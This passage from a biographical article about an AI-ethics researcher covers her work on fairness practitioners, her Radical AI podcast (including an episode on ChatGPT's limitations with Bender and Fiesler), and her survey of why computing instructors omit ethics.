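Their interviews also suggest that Smith's decision tree addresses only part of the problem. It helps people choose among published metrics, but these practitioners mostly wrote their own. They started with metrics from earlier projects, which colleagues had often documented badly, and typically added more than five new ones. One had found little useful research but admitted to not having had much time to look, a problem that a better guide to the literature wouldn't solve.

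All the companies had a dedicated fairness team, but it usually got involved only after a model was running with real users. Most practitioners could choose whether to follow its advice. One said they would normally remove a single problematic feature on request, but anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. This is also satisficing, and it shows how easily the fix that takes the least work can become standard.

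The practitioners much preferred dealing with lawyers, who got involved early and gave clear answers, and several wanted fairness guidance to be equally clear. Smith's research suggests it can't be quite that clear, because when several metrics are defensible, nobody can simply tell an engineer which is correct. Yan and colleagues see the same problem and doubt that fairness rules can work as rigidly as legal ones. A company could still settle some questions in advance, such as which groups take priority and who makes the final decision, so that engineers don't have to. Many of Smith's interviewees at Spotify didn't want to settle such questions alone.

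### Joining Spotify

On 9 May 2025, Fiesler announced that Smith was moving to Spotify as a data scientist. Smith had previously interned at the company, where the people she interviewed for the decision tree included several data scientists.

Fiesler did not say which team Smith was joining or whether the job involved fairness. In her 23 June 2025 entry on the publication of *Pragmatic Fairness*, she called Smith a recent graduate and did not mention an employer. The May announcement therefore appears to be the latest dated public record of the job.

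## The Radical AI podcast, teaching and public speaking

Smith co-hosted Radical AI, a podcast about AI ethics, for more than three years of her doctorate. She also gave interviews on other podcasts, made videos about science fiction, and studied why many computing courses leave out ethics.

### Founding the podcast

Smith and Dylan Doyle-Burke met in Barcelona in early 2020 at FAccT, the conference where she later published much of her research. Doyle-Burke, a former minister, was studying for a PhD in religious studies at the University of Denver. He later joined Smith's department in Boulder and published as Dylan Thomas Doyle.

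In *Changemakers*, an interview later in 2020 with the organization All Tech Is Human, Smith and her co-host said they had both seen universities and technology companies silence people from other disciplines and backgrounds. They looked for an AI ethics podcast that featured such people, found none, and made one. Smith gave another reason on The Good Robot, probably in 2021. The podcasts that did mention ethics often came from large technology companies, and she thought they avoided discussing the important issues directly.

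Smith told Byford that the show launched in mid-April 2020 and that she and Doyle-Burke produced and hosted it together, though she joked that promotion was his job. In *2020 Hindsight*, the show's end-of-year episode, the hosts said it launched in March, but they may have meant the month they started work on it.

The hosts chose the word "radical" for the podcast's name before deciding what it meant. Smith associated it with getting to the root of a problem, especially unequal power, and acknowledged its history in the Black radical tradition. The hosts asked every guest to define the word and say whether their own work was radical.

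The end-of-year episode included some of the guests' answers. One guest chose the word "kindness", and another defined radical as "non algorithmic thinking". A third was suspicious of the term because people who insist that their work is radical are often wrong, and compared this to the way people in industry call everything disruptive. The hosts concluded that they might not want a common definition. Radical AI's website lists "different" and "passionate" among the qualities of radical people.

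The hosts looked mainly for guests whom the field had marginalized, including people of colour, women and LGBTQIA people. Smith told Byford that they wanted to promote under-represented voices over the people who "get all the limelight". But some of their early guests were already prominent. Ruha Benjamin of Princeton spoke about racial justice in technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, spoke about critical race theory and who gets to design AI. The hosts also encouraged listeners to try episodes with guests they had never heard of.

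The two hosts' aims changed during the podcast's first year. They had planned to build a community, but found that many activists and researchers were already doing the work they had in mind, so they decided to tell those people's stories instead. They also wanted to keep themselves out of the centre of the project, which they admitted was difficult as hosts.

### Episodes, listeners and money

In a typical episode, the hosts introduced the subject and the guest, held an interview that usually lasted most of an hour, and then discussed it in what they called a debrief. The website had a transcript and links to further reading.

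The hosts of Radical AI made 50 regular episodes in 2020, more than one a week, but had moved to a monthly schedule by 2023. A podcast directory lists 91 episodes in total, which leaves about 40 for the last two and a half years.

At the end of 2020, the hosts reported nearly 40,000 downloads and listeners in about 50 countries. They said thousands of people were listening every week, but their figures suggest an average of about 1,000 downloads a week, or 800 per episode. The audience may have grown between the spring and December. The hosts also said several professors had used episodes as case studies in technology ethics classes. AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2023) shows that the podcast also reached readers of that AI news site.

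Little is known about Radical AI's funding. The hosts described it as a non-profit organization for public scholarship but did not name a funder. The show had two student interns in spring 2021.

### ChatGPT and the last episodes

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the hosts interviewed the technology executive Deep Dhillon about how it worked. On 1 March, they released a Radical AI episode on ChatGPT's limitations with guests Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Casey Fiesler, Smith's co-adviser.

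Bender explained that a language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, comparing its prediction with the real word, and adjusting its settings. People then rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. She thought there was little new in the technology, and that the novelty was OpenAI letting people all over the world try it.

Fiesler was mainly concerned that people were treating ChatGPT as a search engine. It had told her, wrongly, that a particular Volkswagen did not have all-wheel drive. A search engine would have shown her whether the answer came from Volkswagen's website, but ChatGPT gave her no source to judge. When she asked it to write an application essay for a biology programme and listed herself among the professors, the essay praised her for plant genetics research she had never done.

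The guests disagreed about whether to use ChatGPT at all. Fiesler accepted it for routine emails and other tasks where mistakes matter little, and thought most bad uses involved deception. Bender would not endorse any use, partly because poorly paid workers in Kenya had labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. She also doubted that such systems could ever become accurate, a view that later models have made much harder to defend. Fiesler's objection has held up better, although many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources.

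Smith mostly asked questions. When she brought up Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started producing racist messages within a day in 2016, as an example of a system learning from the internet, Bender corrected her. Bender said that Tay had learned from its users, and that far-right extremists had deliberately corrupted it. ChatGPT's problem was different, because its training data was secret and too large to filter well. For instance, a filter that removes pages containing certain words may catch pornography but also discard pages where LGBTQ people write positively about themselves.

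In the debrief, Smith compared ChatGPT to a blurry image of the internet, an idea she thought she had seen on Twitter. She said ChatGPT's purpose was to produce something that looked like a correct answer. The comparison explains why details go wrong, but not why a wrong answer can sound so certain. Smith also admitted, of her own use of ChatGPT, "I totally trust the responses". She had just spent an hour hearing why she shouldn't, so telling people about ChatGPT's limitations may not be enough to stop them from trusting it too much.

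Only three more episodes followed. In March the hosts discussed Meredith Broussard's book on race, gender and disability bias in technology, and in April they interviewed the philosopher Johnathan Flowers about Twitter and its rival Mastodon. The 21-minute farewell came out on 9 August 2023. Its description on Radical AI's feed includes a thank-you to listeners and refers to the ending as unfortunate, but gives no reason for it. The Flowers interview had come out a week after Smith proposed her dissertation, so she may have needed the time for her research, but that is a guess.

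### Smith as a guest

Smith expressed her broader opinions about AI mostly in three interviews early in her doctorate. She seems to have recorded the Byford interview around September 2020, two months before its release. Datacast introduced her as a second-year student, which suggests a date of 2020 or 2021. She gave the Good Robot interview during her Microsoft internship, probably in 2021.

The Good Robot's hosts introduced their interview with Smith as a discussion of Silicon Valley's speed and the slower pace of ethics work. She said little about pace beyond recalling that computer scientists at Cal Poly had told her to build everything faster.

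She was more concerned that engineers assume technology is the best solution to every problem. On Datacast, she described a framework she had proposed, ETHItechniCAL, in which programmers instead assume that every design decision has a downside and work out who will be affected by it.

Smith particularly disliked the excuse "if I don't make it, somebody else will". She told The Good Robot that an engineer who refuses to build something may stop others from building it. This may be true when few people have the skills, but it is doubtful for something as common as a recommender system. Her dissertation is more cautious about how much choice people in companies have.

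Smith told Byford it was sad that co-design, asking people what they wanted from an AI system, seemed so strange. She hoped that power over technology would shift from people like Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos to the public. Her later focus groups with creators and dating app users were a modest step in that direction, because no platform had to adopt the results.

Smith advised users to learn what a service does with their data, then change their privacy settings or leave if they object. She compared a personalized search engine to a library that sends visitors to one section without telling them about the other 20 floors. She wanted schools to teach children how algorithms work, and platforms to explain how they work while people are using them. She thought TikTok's introductory videos about its feed were a start, though perhaps not completely honest.

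Smith attributed every technology scandal of the previous 20 years to a lack of education, which is surely too strong. In the same interview she described lobbyists who confuse politicians on purpose and companies that hide their privacy settings. Education might help people notice these tactics, but it wouldn't remove a company's reasons for using them. Leaving a platform is also a weak remedy for someone whose friends or customers are all there.

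She mentioned long-term AI risk only briefly. In the interview with Byford, she said she was "adamantly against" the view that robots will come to want to kill people. She feared instead that AI would entrench racism, sexism and other forms of oppression until nobody could undo them.

Byford also asked whether AI could be conscious. Smith said yes, because people have not agreed on what consciousness is and so cannot say that a machine lacks it. This lack of agreement leaves the question open but doesn't justify a yes. Earlier in the conversation, she had said that no AI was conscious yet, as far as anyone knew.

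### Science fiction and the classroom

Robot consciousness was also a recurring subject of *Sci-Fi IRL*, the monthly series that Smith began in autumn 2019 with Shamika Klassen (then Shamika Goddard). Datacast calls it *Sci-Fi in Real Life* and describes it as a YouTube show. For each episode, the two students chose a story they had read, watched or listened to and discussed the ethical problems it raised for existing technology. Smith thought the most relevant problem was who is responsible when software causes harm: the programmer, the manager, the company or the user. She did not claim to have an answer. One of her three favourite episodes was about the television series *Black Mirror*.

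Klassen also led separate research with Fiesler on an exercise called the Black Mirror Writers Room, in which students imagine how a technology might go wrong. They published their paper in March 2022, according to Fiesler. Smith wanted to teach the same skill, ethical speculation, to all computer scientists.

In summer 2020, Smith taught an introductory programming course in the information science department and put ethics into every module. When students learned to arrange data in a table, for example, they also discussed how companies exploit people's data. They wrote an algorithm for a self-driving car that had to decide whom to save, instead of programming a grocery checklist. Smith told Byford that students learned as much coding as they would have in an ordinary version of the course and enjoyed the realistic assignments most. This is a teacher's impression, since she did not describe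 any comparison between the two versions.

By the time of the Good Robot interview, she had a clearer idea of what such a course should contain. She wanted students to judge the effects of their work for themselves, rather than telling them what was right or wrong or teaching them one theory, such as utilitarianism. But she also wanted them to accept that no technology is neutral, an argument she took from the political theorist Langdon Winner, and that they can change what gets built. These are substantial claims too, and a student who judges independently might reject them.

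### Why instructors leave ethics out

At Cal Poly, Smith wondered why her data science class taught web scraping without covering its ethics. She later asked instructors about such omissions for a study that she and four colleagues presented in March 2023 at SIGCSE, a computing education conference. *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors included Klassen and Doyle, reports a survey of 138 people who taught computing in higher education, nearly 92% of them in the United States.

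Each instructor answered questions about one course they taught and about ethics teaching in general. The researchers did not define ethics. Of the courses, 76 included ethics and 42 did not. The paper doesn't account for the other 20.

Some 93% of instructors agreed that students gain value from discussing ethics in computing classes, and 67% felt confident about including it. But 51% thought that some computing topics have no ethical component, and mathematical courses were a common example. One algorithms instructor was passionate about ethics but said "it really doesn't fit in". Another instructor, who did include ethics, thought it a disservice to teach anything involving algorithms without discussing algorithmic bias.

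Smith and colleagues sorted the reasons for leaving ethics out into six groups:

- Other courses or departments should teach it.
- Technical topics have priority.
- The course has nothing to do with ethics.
- The instructor does not control the curriculum.
- There is too little time, incentive or encouragement.
- Ethics distracts students from the core material.

The paper calls these barriers, but 60% of the instructors who left ethics out said no specific barrier had stopped them. Many had apparently decided ethics didn't belong in their course. More time or better materials might help instructors who want to teach ethics, but would do little for those who think it irrelevant. Smith and colleagues recommend more research on why instructors think this.

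Among those who already taught ethics, 55% named online materials as their most helpful resource, and about a third named collaboration with people at their own institution. Several said there were plenty of resources for beginners but few for advanced courses.

The clearest statistical result was that instructors who had colleagues or other contacts to discuss ethics with were more likely to teach it. The association was moderate (0.376, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one) and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that community support helps. It may, but people who teach ethics also have more reason to look for others who do, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

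The survey probably overstates instructors' interest in ethics, because the invitation mentioned the topic and, as the researchers acknowledge, people with no interest in it may not have responded. The 93% figure is therefore a poor guide to computing instructors in general, but the reasons for leaving ethics out are still informative because even respondents interested in ethics gave them.

Smith and colleagues suggest that universities count new ethics material towards tenure, give instructors time to write it, and encourage philosophers and computer scientists to teach together. They recommend both separate ethics courses and ethics lessons within technical courses. They argue that a machine learning instructor could learn enough about the ethics of machine learning to teach it without needing to read Kant.

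*Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (2025), a later survey of 318 computing educators in the United States, offers some support for that division of labour. The educators, 56 of whom had never taught ethics, commonly included ethical frameworks in their courses but rated learning them among the least important outcomes.
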